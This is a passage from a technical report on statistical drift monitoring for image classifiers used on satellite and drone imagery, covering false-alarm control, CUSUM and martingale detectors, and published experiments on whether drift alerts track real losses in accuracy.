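The alert threshold is valid only for the kind of drift that developers simulated. A KS gap of 0.07 in brightness may accompany a five-point drop in performance when cloud causes it, but no drop when the satellite merely passed over half an hour earlier. Developers therefore need to repeat the procedure for each condition they expect to matter.

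### Testing many statistics at once

A monitor that tests 20 independent statistics, each at the 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm per batch (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Real image statistics are correlated, for example mean brightness and the share of saturated pixels, so the true chance is usually lower, but still far above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests. With 20 statistics, each one then triggers an alert only if its p-value is below 0.0025, and the chance of any false alarm in a batch falls to 5%. With one batch a day, that still means about 18 false alarms a year. Reducing this to one a year requires a limit of 1/365 for each batch, or about 0.00014 for each statistic.

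Such a strict limit reduces sensitivity less than one might expect. For a batch of 200 and a reference set of 10,000, the KS cut-off is 0.097 when one statistic is tested at the 5% level. It rises to 0.131 with the Bonferroni correction for 20 statistics, and to 0.156 when the limit is one false alarm a year.

False discovery rate control is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged statistics. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. It finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that statistic and every one ranked before it. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03. Their limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure flags the first three if no larger p-value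 is within its limit. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

DataEval recommends Bonferroni when any single changed feature would justify action, and false discovery rate control for identifying which features changed. False discovery rate control doesn't reduce needless alerts, because when nothing has changed, every flag is false, and at a 5% setting about 5% of batches still get at least one flag. It makes sense to raise the alert under a strict limit, then use false discovery rate control to list the statistics that probably changed.

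### Testing again and again

False alarms also accumulate over time. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) calculates that 81 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 98.4% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) found that a test designed for a single use soon exceeded its stated false-alarm rate when they applied it continuously. Correcting for the repeated tests made it much less able to detect real changes.

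Many monitors use a sliding window, which drops the oldest image whenever a new one arrives. Consecutive tests then share nearly all their images, so if one raises no alert, the next probably won't either. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2023) found that the false-alarm rate at each step could be orders of magnitude below the nominal limit. The chance of a false alarm still grows over a year of testing, but the limit alone doesn't determine the rate. The monitor may also be less sensitive than its users would accept.

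A more useful approach is to choose the average time between false alarms, known as the average run length, and find the limit that produces it. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, do this by simulation. They repeatedly set aside some reference images at random, treat them as new arrivals and compare them with the rest. Both sets come from the same reference images, so every alert is false. They adjust the limits until the chance of an alert at each step gives the chosen average run length. No image may appear in both sets, because the sets would then look too similar and the limits would be too low.

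If a monitor tests daily, has the same chance of a false alarm each day, and averages one false alarm a year, that chance is 1/365 each day and about 8% over the first month. Keeping the daily chance constant is important because a monitor can often give a false alarm early and still have a long average run length, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) note in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. For example, a monitor that gives a false alarm on day 1 in half of its deployments and on day 1,999 in the other half has an average run length of 1,000 days.

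### Adding up evidence over time

A test that uses only today's batch ignores the fact that yesterday's images were also slightly dark. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method adds up small deviations:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + y_t − k)

Here y_t is the difference between today's batch average and its usual value, in standard deviations of that average. The monitor raises an alert when C exceeds a limit h. It keeps a second sum to detect changes in the other direction. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the usual advice to set k at half the shift one wants to detect quickly. With k = 0.5 and a shift of 1 standard deviation, the sum grows by 0.5 a day on average and reaches 5 in about ten days.

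JMP, a maker of statistical software, compares this setting with a Shewhart chart, which judges each value separately. The table gives the average number of values before an alert.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small, lasting shifts much sooner than the Shewhart chart, which is slightly faster for sudden large ones. Shifts in the table are in standard deviations of the daily average, which varies much less than single images do. If each average covers 100 independent images, a shift of 1 in the table is 0.1 standard deviations of single images.

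Medical researchers have applied control charts of this kind to imaging software. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) combines them with out-of-distribution scores for radiology images.

The run lengths in the table depend on knowing how the daily average normally varies, but methods based on betting don't require that knowledge. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to guess which of two images is more recent, one from the original data and one newly arrived. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.46 after each right guess and by 0.54 after each wrong one. The two factors average 1, so without a change the score doesn't tend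 to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Thirteen right guesses in a row are enough to pass 100. In 300 simulated runs with no shift, the monitor gave two false alarms.

A score with this property is called a martingale. Conformal martingales base their bets on how strange each new image ranks among all the images so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the data.

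A martingale can lose most of its value during a long quiet period and then take a long time to recover after a real change. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) therefore also tried a CUSUM version, which raises an alert when the martingale reaches c times its lowest earlier value. *Testing randomness* (2019) proves that the average time to the first false alarm is then at least c observations. With one observation a day, c = 365 guarantees an average of at least a year. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) calls this kind of guarantee conservative and suggests using simulation to find the c that gives the desired frequency of false alarms.

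The standard conformal methods can be slow. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that their detection delay can grow with the square root of the average run length, and they propose versions whose delay grows only with its logarithm. If a user raises the run length from 100 to 10,000, the square root grows tenfold and the logarithm only doubles. For long runs, the delay of the new versions is approximately

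delay = ln(average run length) / D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. For a bell curve that shifts by 1 standard deviation, D is 0.5, so a run length of 10,000 implies a delay of about 18 observations. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, D is 0.02 and the delay is about 460. *What Changed?* (2026) measured the practical cost of a betting method as a 20% longer delay, with no false alarms in its tests.

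### Images from the same pass

The limits above assume that images are independent, but images from one pass over one place share the same sun, haze, sensor and ground. In a batch of 200 tiles from a single satellite pass, all the tiles have nearly the same off-nadir angle, so the batch's running total jumps from 0 to 1 at that angle. If the reference angles are well spread, the KS gap is then at least 0.50, whatever the batch's angle. This is above the 5% cut-off of 0.097 for 200 independent images, so every such batch would raise an alert.

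A formula from survey statistics gives the approximate number of independent images that a batch is worth:

effective number = m / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of images, g is the number from each pass, and ρ is the correlation between images from the same pass. With 200 images from 10 passes and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of images is 19. The KS cut-off for 19 images is about 0.31. The formula applies to averages, so this cut-off is only a guide for KS.

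Luo and colleagues dealt with the problem by using one random image from each episode, in their case a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. This is simple but discards most of the data. Developers can instead keep all the images and resample whole passes. They group the reference images by pass, draw as many passes as a normal batch contains, and measure how much the images in them differ from those in the remaining passes. They repeat this many times and set the threshold at, say, the difference that only 1% of the draws exceed. If passes on the same day share weather, developers should resample whole days instead.

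Permutation tests must also shuffle whole passes, so one new pass provides little evidence. With 10 reference passes and one new one, there are only 11 ways to choose which pass counts as new, so the p-value can't fall below 1/11, or about 9%. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 reference passes, and limiting false alarms to one in 365 tests takes at least 364 reference passes.

### Past batches and seasonal baselines

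Developers can also set limits from the spread between past batches. DataEval's chunked mode divides the reference set into chunks, calculates the drift statistic for each, and sets limits from the average and standard deviation of the results. Its tutorial on everyday photographs used five chunks, which gave limits of 17.78 and 18.59 for the average nearest-neighbour distance. The clean chunks of new photographs scored 18.01 and 18.34, and the noisy ones scored more than 20.

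Five chunks are too few for a reliable limit. If the values follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 30 chunks, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.3 times. The chunks should be real days or passes, because randomly mixed chunks would all look alike and make the limits too tight. Developers should also remove past batches with known faults, because those batches would make the limits too loose.

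Ordinary variation includes the seasons, so a winter batch should be compared with earlier winters, just as a night batch should be compared with other nights. The simplest baseline for a January batch is images of the same region from previous Januaries. But three years of data include only three Januaries, which may all have been mild.

Another approach is to predict each statistic from the conditions and monitor the difference between the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the reference images of a region have a mean brightness of 110 at noon in June, when the sun is 60 degrees high, and 80 at noon in December, when it is 17 degrees high. A batch with a brightness of 82 is then 28 levels below the prediction in June but 2 above it in December. This method uses the whole year's images to estimate one relationship. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes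 a medical equivalent for chest X-ray software, a CUSUM that adjusts for patients' age and sex. The paper cautions that these two factors may not account for all the differences between groups of patients. Similarly, sun elevation won't account for every difference between seasons.

If the classifier was never trained on snow, a snowy January may match previous Januaries even though accuracy is poor every year. The monitor therefore still needs the range check against the training data.

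### Batch size and delay

Larger batches reveal smaller changes but take longer to collect. The table shows how many independent images a test of the average needs to have a 90% chance of detecting a shift in one direction. The last column uses the limit that gives one false alarm a year in daily tests.

| Shift, in standard deviations of single images | 5% limit | Limit of 1/365 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 17 |
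| 0.5 | 35 | 66 |
| 0.2 | 215 | 412 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of images needed to detect it, while the much stricter false-alarm limit only about doubles that number. At 100 independent images a day, a shift of 0.2 takes about four days to detect under the stricter limit. If the 100 daily images come from five passes, with a correlation of 0.5 within each pass, they are equivalent to fewer than 10 independent images, and detecting the same shift takes about six weeks. Adding passes would shorten that time far more than adding tiles from the same passes, which would hardly help.

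If a lens fogs halfway through a batch, the batch average moves only half as far as it would if every image were affected, so the monitor may not raise an alert until the next batch. Running a short window for large faults alongside a CUSUM for slow changes can reduce this problem. Both methods can raise false alarms, so developers have to set their limits to keep the combined number within what operators accept. If operators accept two false alarms a year, for example, developers can set each method to produce one.

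## How reliably do these comparisons detect a shift in experiments?

Researchers test a drift detector by repeatedly giving it batches from a changed source and measuring the share that trigger an alert, called the detection rate. They also need to test it on batches from the original source, because a detector that always raises an alert has a perfect detection rate but is useless. When images arrive one at a time, researchers measure the delay, which is the number of images that pass before the first alert. The tests below use civilian aerial and satellite scenes, retinal photographs, a flight simulator and small everyday pictures, but no military imagery.

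### Batches of 16 to 64 aerial scenes

Almansour and Tonguz ran the test that most resembles reconnaissance monitoring. They trained three networks on the RESISC45 image collection and used two other collections, UC Merced and AID, to represent images seen after deployment. ResNet-18, the weakest network, lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy on UC Merced and about 9 on AID, so a good monitor should detect both changes.

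The monitors compared embeddings in separate windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. Almansour and Tonguz tried four tests from each of two open-source libraries. The Alibi-Detect tests were the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, the Cramér-von Mises test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference, which estimates the difference between two distributions directly. The NannyML tests were the KS test, the Wasserstein distance, and the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distances, which both measure how little two distributions overlap.

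With ResNet-18 embeddings and UC Merced images, the Cramér-von Mises test had consistently high detection rates, even with windows of 16 images. The Hellinger distance detected the shift in few of the smallest windows but improved as the windows grew. Larger windows generally helped, but the same test could behave differently with another network or image collection, so a developer can't assume that the best test in this experiment will be the best elsewhere.

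Shifts are hard to detect with only 16 images. A Bonferroni correction for the 512 numbers in a ResNet-18 embedding lowers the 5% significance limit to about 0.0001 for each number. I roughly estimate that, with a large reference set, at least one number must then have a KS gap of about 0.55 to raise an alert in a window of 16, or about 0.28 in a window of 64. With 16 images, therefore, only a large change in part of the embedding will raise an alert.

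The main text of the paper gives no false-alarm rate for windows of unchanged RESISC45 images and doesn't state the alert limits. Without this information, a test's high detection rate may only reflect a loose limit, and a difference between the two libraries' KS tests may come from their settings. Some tests react to a change of collection within 16 images, but the results can't show which test is best.

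A developer can estimate the false-alarm rate by cutting held-out images from the original collection into windows of the same size and counting the alerts. This takes many windows, because a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would still raise no alerts on 60 unchanged windows about 5% of the time. Sixty windows of 64 images require 3,840 images.

### Scores for single images

Almansour and Tonguz also tested six out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. On the same shift, with ResNet-18, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.77, where 0.5 is random guessing. At a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly, the scores misclassified 83–88% of the other. For example, if the threshold catches 95% of the new images, it also flags most of the familiar ones.

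A score this weak can still detect a shift when averaged over a batch of images. If the scores of familiar and new images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.73 means that the centres of the curves are 0.87 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of 12 independent images would then detect the shift 90% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. With a limit of one false alarm in 365 tests, the same detection rate would require 22 images.

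Ekim and colleagues obtained much better separation with TARDIS, a detector for satellite imagery that tests one image at a time and learns from a sample of the new images.

1. Run known images and new images through the classifier, and keep the internal values of one layer for each.
2. Sort all the images into clusters with similar values.
3. Label the new images in a cluster "out of distribution" if known images make up less than a set share of it, such as 10%, and "familiar" otherwise.
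4. Train a simple second classifier on these labels, and use it to score every later image.

In one of the 17 tests, the known images came from western Europe and the new ones from eastern Europe, and the AUROC was 0.89. In six tests with a different disaster, place or date, it ranged from 0.93 to 1.00. The other ten tests left one type of land cover out of the classifier's training and checked whether the detector recognised it as new. The AUROC was 1.00 for sea and lakes, 0.81 for rivers and 0.56 for highways. The detector probably did little better than guessing on highways because a highway fills only a narrow strip of a tile that otherwise looks like fields or houses. This suggests it may also struggle to spot a new type of vehicle.

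The claim that TARDIS matches the best existing detectors is uncertain because its reported scores are inconsistent. Its individual results average about 0.95 for changes of place, date or disaster and 0.88 for the missing classes, but the table comparing it with other detectors lists 0.98 and 0.95. The best of the other detectors scored 0.95 and 0.93. If the lower figures for TARDIS are correct, it matches that detector on the first kind of change and does worse on the second.

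Results also depend heavily on the images. The classifier's own highest class score, one of the simplest OOD scores, averaged 0.92 in Ekim and colleagues' place, date and disaster tests but only 0.72 on the UC Merced shift.

TARDIS doesn't test whether anything has changed. In a worldwide trial with a model that outlines farm fields, Ekim and colleagues used 500 known patches and 1,200 new ones. The detector mostly flagged deserts and polar regions, which look nothing like the farmland in training. But even if both sets had come from the same source, a random cluster of eight patches would contain no known patch about 6% of the time, and step 3 would label all eight as out of distribution. It makes more sense to run a batch test first, then use a detector like this to find the unfamiliar images.

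### How detection depends on the size of the change

Rabanser and colleagues compared the widest range of batch sizes, from 10 to 10,000 images, although they used tiny pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They added noise, rotated, shifted and enlarged the pictures, altered them to fool the classifier, or removed part of one class. They then tested for a shift at a 5% significance level. Their best method overall ran a separate KS test on each of the classifier's output scores. The table gives its average detection rate.

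| Change | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 14% | 36% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 39% | 38% | 57% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 78% | 82% | 92% | 96% | 100% |

Each figure averages several kinds of change over only five random draws of the data, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the overall pattern is clear enough. The comparisons detect a large change in most batches of 50 but miss a small one in nearly half the batches of 10,000.

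The share of altered pictures matters as much as the strength of the alteration. When Rabanser and colleagues altered every picture, the method detected 64% of the changes in batches of 100. When they altered one picture in ten, it detected 25% in batches of 100 and 54% in batches of 1,000. They suggest that scoring pictures individually may work better when few are altered.

Removing part of one class was also hard to detect. The detection rate was 7% with 100 images, 33% with 500 and 70% with 10,000. This sort of label shift would occur if a vehicle type became rarer in a region, and a monitor might need months of images to detect it.

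One of their tests changed the viewing angle, using photographs of 100 objects taken from all around. One half-circle of views was the reference set and the other half was the new batch. The monitor detected the difference, and it correctly raised no alert when the views were randomly mixed. The classifier still performed well on the new views. The angle here is the direction around the object, which is closer to a satellite's compass direction than to its off-nadir angle.

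### Retinal images and the cost of training a detector

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) ran the most thorough medical test, in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from many US hospitals and a classifier that grades eye damage from diabetes. For each test, they built a batch from only one kind of patient or image already present in the reference set, so no single photograph was unusual. A similar shift occurs when a satellite that normally takes a range of views starts to take only steep ones.

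A domain classifier, which learns to tell new images from reference images, did better overall than MMD with a learned similarity score or separate KS tests on the grading network's outputs. The table shows the domain classifier's detection rate after training on 1,000 new and 1,000 reference images.

| What the batch contained | 10 images | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
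| Only patients with other eye diseases | 36% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only one ethnic group | 39% | 63% | 72% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Only images of the lowest usable quality | 14% | 29% | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Only women | 6% | 7% | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

Unlike the main text of the aerial study, the paper reports false alarms. All three methods kept their false alarm rates close to the intended 5%, so the rates in the last row amount to no detection. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from these photographs, but the domain classifier detected the change in patients' sex in 79% of batches of 500 once it had been trained on 30,000 images.

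The batch sizes in the table understate how many new images the method needs. The monitor must first train on 1,000 images from the new source, so an alert from a batch of 100 requires 1,100 images in total. Rabanser and colleagues took the training images from the batch itself, which largely explains why the same method, a domain classifier, detected only 21% of changes at 100 images and 67% at 10,000.

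KS tests on a classifier's outputs require no training on images from the new source. In experiments by Koch and colleagues, the tests always detected batches from patients with other eye diseases, even with only 100 images per batch. They also detected photographs too poor to interpret, a kind absent from the reference set, with only about 50 images. They missed subtler changes, including a batch drawn only from the largest ethnic group, which already supplied about 70% of the reference images. A monitor for overhead imagery would probably have the same difficulty if a sensor that supplied most of the reference images began to supply all the new ones.

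Shrinking the images or the detector's network can make detection much less reliable. When Koch and colleagues reduced the photographs from 512 to 96 pixels across, the domain classifier's detection rate for low-quality images in batches of 100 fell from 81% to 45%, because shrinking an image removes the fine detail in which blur and noise are visible. ResNet-18 did nearly as well as the larger ResNet-50, but a network with only four layers detected just 6% of these batches. Developers who simplify a detector to fit on a drone should therefore repeat the tests with the simplified version.

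### Delay in a flight simulator

Luo and colleagues tested their recency-prediction monitor, which bets on which of two images is newer, on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A camera outside the aircraft photographed each run, and the monitor used one random image per run. In one experiment, the monitor learned from 200 runs with the camera in its normal position, then received images from a camera knocked slightly askew. It raised an alert in all 100 trials, after an average of 21.8 images, and raised none in 100 trials with the camera still in its normal position.

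In a second experiment, the monitor trained on morning and afternoon images and then received evening images in chronological order. The table compares it with two conformal martingales, one using pixels and the other using embeddings, which accumulate evidence of a shift based on how unusual each new image is.

| Monitor | Average images before an alert | Trials with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14 | 0 of 100 |
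| Conformal martingale on embeddings | 37 | 1 of 100 |
| Conformal martingale on pixels | 161 | 34 of 100 |

The new monitor can't raise an alert before its thirteenth image at this setting, so its average of 14 images is close to the fastest possible. On the simulator's clock, its alert came at 5:12 p.m. on average. The aircraft, which was steered by a separate vision system, began to run off the runway consistently after about 6:20. The pixel-based martingale raised its alert at 7:25, too late to help.

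Recency prediction didn't have the advantage for every kind of change. On small everyday photographs, it needed about 316 images to detect JPEG compression, while the martingale on embeddings needed 36. Compression is a common change in military video, since operators may reduce the data rate when a radio link is poor. A monitor that relies on recency prediction alone could be slow to detect it.

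A delay of 22 images here means 22 separate taxi runs. The equivalent for a satellite is 22 passes, or about three weeks at one pass a day, even if each pass produced thousands of tiles. The simulator also applied the new camera angle to every image at once. A fleet in which one drone in ten has a loose camera would take much longer to trigger an alert.

### Computing time

Waiting for images usually takes far longer than the calculation. The six single-image scores that Almansour and Tonguz timed took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, so even the slowest could handle about 270 images a second. The window tests took longer, and their speed depended on the software as well as the statistical test. Alibi-Detect's KS test was faster than NannyML's, and its MMD and density-difference tests were faster still because they ran on the graphics processor.

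These times exclude loading the image, running the classifier to obtain the embedding, and filling the window. The comparisons would also run more slowly on a small drone without a powerful processor. Recency prediction takes longer because it retrains its network after every image. Each update took less than two seconds on a laptop, which is fast enough for one image per flight but not for every frame of a video.

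TARDIS processes a patch covering about 6.6 square kilometres in 0.003 seconds. Ekim and colleagues calculate that a single graphics processor could screen mainland Africa in under four hours. Their timing also excludes the time the main network takes to produce its internal values.

### Metadata compared with pixels

All these detectors work from pixels, embeddings or classifier outputs. None of the five studies runs a metadata monitor on the same images, so their results don't show whether one would detect a shift in overhead imagery sooner.

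The retinal study allows a rough estimate of how much sooner metadata could reveal a shift. About 60% of its reference images came from women. If a metadata field recorded each patient's sex, ten unrelated patients would be enough to reveal a batch made up only of women, because the chance of drawing ten women in a row from the reference set is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. The domain classifier needed 30,000 training images and a batch of 500 to detect the same change most of the time. When a file correctly records the condition that changed, such as which sensor was used, metadata should reveal the shift from far fewer images.

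Koch and colleagues designed their method for conditions that nobody records, and the simulated camera is an example. Software often calculates a drone camera's line of sight from the aircraft's attitude and the camera's intended mounting angle. If somebody knocks the camera askew, the recorded angle may stay the same even though the pixels change. A military monitor therefore needs both metadata and image statistics.

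### Which detector for which batch size?

None of these batch tests is dependable with about ten images. The best detection rates for subtle or moderate changes were under 40%, so checking metadata or reviewing images individually is a better choice. A Cramér-von Mises test on embeddings or KS tests on the classifier's outputs can use 16 to 64 independent images to detect a large change that affects nearly every image, such as a new image supplier.

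Batches of 100 to 500 images can reveal moderate changes, such as a switch to poorer images. A domain classifier becomes worthwhile with about 1,000 images from the new source, so it suits a monthly check better than early warning. Small changes, and changes that affect a tenth of the images, can go undetected even in batches of 1,000 or more.

### From civilian scenes to military targets

These batch sizes are optimistic for operational imagery, because most of the experiments drew their images at random from large collections. A batch of 64 tiles from a single satellite pass may provide only as much information as about two independent images. A fair military test would draw whole passes or flights and report alerts on both changed and unchanged ones.

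The results should apply best to changes that affect the whole image. A new sensor, heavy haze or a much steeper view alters every tile, as the change of collection did in the aerial test. The results should apply less well to changes in the target. A vehicle covers so little of a tile that new camouflage could make the classifier miss every vehicle without the monitor raising an alert.

Many military systems use object detectors, which find and label each vehicle in a scene. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, most OOD methods are for image classifiers and very few for object detection. These studies also do not test radar or thermal images, whose noise and contrast differ from those of ordinary photographs.

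## Does a drift alert mean that the classifier has become less accurate?

No. An alert means that the incoming images differ from the reference set by more than the monitor's limit allows. The classifier may have become less accurate, stayed the same or improved, and it can also become much worse without any alert. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* therefore separates harmful shifts from harmless ones. Write R_S for the classifier's error rate on images like its training data, R_T for its error rate on the new images, and ε for the largest increase that users accept. A shift is harmful if

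R_T > R_S + ε

An input monitor does not measure either error rate, because calculating them requires the correct labels. Developers can still use an alert to estimate the classifier's accuracy if they already know how accurate it is under each condition.

### From a new mix of angles to an expected accuracy

In the off-nadir example, 70% of the training images but only 30% of the new batch have angles below 20 degrees. Suppose that the classifier labels 95% of images correctly below 20 degrees and 75% above. Its expected accuracy is then

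Training mix: 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 75% = 89%

New mix: 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 75% = 81%

The expected loss in accuracy is eight percentage points. This calculation uses only the new batch's metadata and the old test results sorted by angle, so the new batch doesn't need labels.

The same calculation can also show a gain in accuracy. A batch in which every angle is below 20 degrees has a KS gap of at least 0.30 from the training images, far above the 5% cut-off of 0.097 for 200 images. The batch would trigger an alert even though expected accuracy rises from 89% to 95%, because KS measures the size of a change and does not measure whether the new images are easier or harder.

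Both results assume that accuracy within each range of angles stays the same. That assumption can fail if something else changes along with the angle, for instance if the new steep views were all shot at dusk. For conditions absent from training, the developers have no accuracy figure to carry over. Suppose that the 40% of the batch above 30 degrees lies between 45 and 55 degrees, where the developers have no images. The rest of the batch contributes 0.30 × 95% + 0.30 × 75% = 51 percentage points. Overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 51%, if the classifier gets every steep view wrong, to 91%, if it gets every one right. Only labelled images at those angles can narrow that range.

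### Alerts without a measured loss

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier scored each X-ray for 14 conditions. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, an unfamiliar pattern of lung damage became common and many other patients stayed away from the hospitals. A test that combined embeddings with the classifier's outputs detected the change after a delay. But the classifier's average AUROC (the probability that a patient with a condition scores higher than one without it) hardly changed.

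A large, obvious shift can therefore leave AUROC, the usual performance figure, unchanged. But a steady AUROC doesn't prove that users noticed no difference, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common a condition is. If missile launchers become so rare that most of a classifier's detections are false, its AUROC can stay the same. Averaging across conditions can also hide losses. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospitals, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for single conditions were more sensitive. The labels used for scoring also came from software that extracted them from radiologists' reports, and drift can affect such software as well.

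Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed how an alert can occur when the classifier's outputs don't change at all. The last layer of their chest X-ray networks calculates its scores z from the embedding h:

z = Wh + b

W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Changing the embedding by δ leaves every score the same if Wδ = 0. Each embedding had 1,024 numbers, but the scores depended on only 11 independent combinations of them, so the embedding could change in many ways without changing any score. Badea and colleagues made six such changes. A monitor that compared embeddings raised an alert for all six, while a monitor that compared five of the scores raised none.

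They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blur, noise and rotation. The embedding monitor raised an alert in 97% of these tests and the score monitor in 52%. In a typical test, about 87% of the change in the embeddings had no effect on the five scores.

The best predictor of harm depended on how harm was measured, so monitoring only the outputs may not be enough. The average change in the output probabilities was the best predictor of a worse Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and the truth. Its predictions were about twice as accurate as assuming the average harm from the other kinds of alteration. For losses of AUROC and F1, the same signal did worse than that assumption, and a measure based on embeddings did best. The two main networks also had AUROCs of only 0.73 and 0.71 on these X-rays, below the study's preset minimum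 of 0.75. Two newer networks that passed their own, lower minimum showed the same gap between embedding alerts and score alerts.

How serious a change looks to a person is also a poor guide to whether accuracy has fallen. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network on pictures of handwritten digits after blurring them, drawing zigzags over them, or slightly moving and distorting the digits. The last change is arguably the least troublesome to a human reader, but it was the only one that consistently raised the network's error rate beyond their ten-point tolerance.

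### CheXstray and its successor

Some developers have tried to build a drift score that follows accuracy. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, combined image metadata, embeddings and classifier outputs from chest X-rays. The metadata included the view position, the maker of the machine and the exposure. CheXstray compares the last 30 days with a reference set and merges the results into one score:

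score = Σ α (m − ζ) / η

Here m is one drift statistic, and ζ and η are its usual mean and standard deviation. The weight α is the strength of the correlation between m and the classifier's performance on validation images, so statistics that correlate more strongly with performance count for more. Soin and colleagues set the signs so that a lower score means less similarity to the reference set.

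A test of the score used X-rays from a Spanish hospital and a classifier trained on front views. When side views entered the stream, AUROC fell from above 0.90 to about 0.85 and the score fell to about −4. When only side views remained, AUROC fell to about 0.75 and the score to about −8. With children's X-rays, however, the score dropped sharply while performance fell much less.

The main test by Soin and colleagues also favoured the method. They deliberately lowered the classifier's performance by picking diseased patients with low classifier scores and healthy patients with high ones. That choice changes the classifier outputs that CheXstray monitors, so some agreement between the drift score and the classifier's performance was built in. They had used similarly hard images to set the drift score's weights.

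In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested an improved version, MMC+, on a real change. They used 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, dated July 2019 to June 2021. The MMC+ score, which is higher when there is more drift, began to rise quickly in mid-March 2020, passed its alert limit in early April and stayed above it. The table shows how often AUROC for four of the nine findings stayed within its normal range, defined as three standard deviations either side of its reference-period average.

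| Finding | Score below the limit | Score above the limit | AUROC after March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% | Fell |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% | Rose from May |
| Partly collapsed lung | 90.7% | 38.5% | Rose slightly |
| Fluid in the lungs | 84.5% | 81.0% | Moved both ways |

One alert therefore accompanied a clear loss, a clear gain and almost no change in the same classifier's performance. Merkow and colleagues call a high score "a sensitive but not specific indicator of performance shifts". Its sensitivity is doubtful for enlarged hearts, however, because AUROC was outside its normal range in 29% of the windows without an alert. All the windows above the limit followed the start of the pandemic, so the evidence comes from a single event at one hospital. The 713 windows are also not independent, because neighbouring ones shared 29 of their 30 days.

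The metadata showed a likely reason for the loss. By mid-2020, the share of X-rays with the beam entering from the front had risen from under 20% to over 40%. The heart is further from the detector in this position and looks larger, which makes an enlarged heart harder to recognise. A change of off-nadir angle similarly changes how a target looks. But the pandemic changed the mix of patients at the same time, so the change in view may not explain the whole loss.

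In some studies, drift alerts do coincide with drops in performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a classifier that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its performance fell when the images came from a new manufacturer's machine, a different age group or the emergency department. A KS test detected drift in all three cases, though only just for the emergency department. Whether alerts coincide with drops in performance depends on the classifier and the type of change, so developers have to measure this for their own classifiers.

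### Losses that raise no alert

A headquarters might decide that, from Monday, a launcher vehicle without its missiles counts as a truck. If 3% of tiles show such vehicles and the classifier still labels them "launcher", its error rate rises by three percentage points. The new rule doesn't change the metadata, pixels, embeddings or output scores, so comparing them with Sunday's can't reveal the drop in accuracy.

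A new vehicle variant is slightly easier to detect because it changes some pixels. But if it closely resembles a class in the training data, its embedding will probably be close to that class, and the classifier may give it the wrong label with high confidence. A batch test would detect the variant only if it were both common and visibly different.

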